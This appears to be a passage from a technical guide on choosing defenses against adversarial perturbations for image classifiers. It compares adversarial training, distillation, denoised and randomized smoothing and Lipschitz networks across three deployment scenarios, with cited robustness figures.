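Suppose a phone has to label each camera frame with a network the size of ResNet-18, and the threat is an ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255. Labeling every frame leaves too little time for randomized smoothing's vote or for purification, so the choice is between adversarial training and distillation.

Extra data seems to help small networks more than a teacher does. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, the best small network was trained on 100 million synthetic images and has 87.35% clean accuracy and 58.50% robust accuracy. The best one trained without extra data has 85.71% and 52.48%. CGARD's distilled student, also trained without extra data, has almost the same robust accuracy (52.5%) but only 83.0% clean accuracy, so good data augmentation can match a teacher.

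The developer should adversarially train the small network on generated pictures. If generating millions of pictures is impractical and a suitable robust teacher is available, the developer can use distillation instead, especially for networks even smaller than ResNet-18, which gained more from a teacher. The developer could also prune a large robust network, but results vary. One compressed WideResNet-28-10 has 57.14% robust accuracy, and one compressed ResNet-18 has 40.41%.

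### A fixed third-party classifier

Suppose a company can query an image classifier but not change it. Denoised smoothing is the best choice if the pictures are ordinary photographs and the expected changes are small in ℓ2 length. In tests by Choi and colleagues, an unmodified ResNet-50 behind an unadapted text-to-image denoiser certified 47.0% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5 and 27.4% at radius 1.0. With this setup, the company wouldn't need any training data.

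With randomized smoothing, the company would need to pay for 100 queries per label and 10,000 per certificate. If that is too expensive, it can use a purifier with a single query, but should rely on it only against careless attackers. For satellite or medical pictures, the company should first measure how often the classifier correctly labels denoised copies. If that share is low, adding votes will not help, and the money is better spent on replacing the classifier.

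### A low-volume decision that needs a guarantee

Finally, an office might check 50 pictures a day and have a person who can review any picture the system cannot certify. Processing 10,000 noisy copies of a picture takes four minutes, or a little over three hours a day for all 50, so time is not a constraint.

The office should use smoothing, with a classifier trained or fine-tuned on the kind of pictures it handles, and choose σ for the radius it needs. It should set the failure probability to one in a million, in case someone submits the same picture repeatedly. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, this lowers the largest possible radius only from 1.60 to 1.50. The reviewer should check all pictures that fall short of the required radius and a sample of the certified ones, because a certified label can still be wrong.

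Two requirements would change the decision. If the rules allow no sampling error, the office needs a Lipschitz network and must accept smaller radii or more manual reviews. If the guarantee must cover ℓ∞ changes of several brightness levels on full-size photographs, none of these methods can certify a useful share of the pictures, so a person should review them all.
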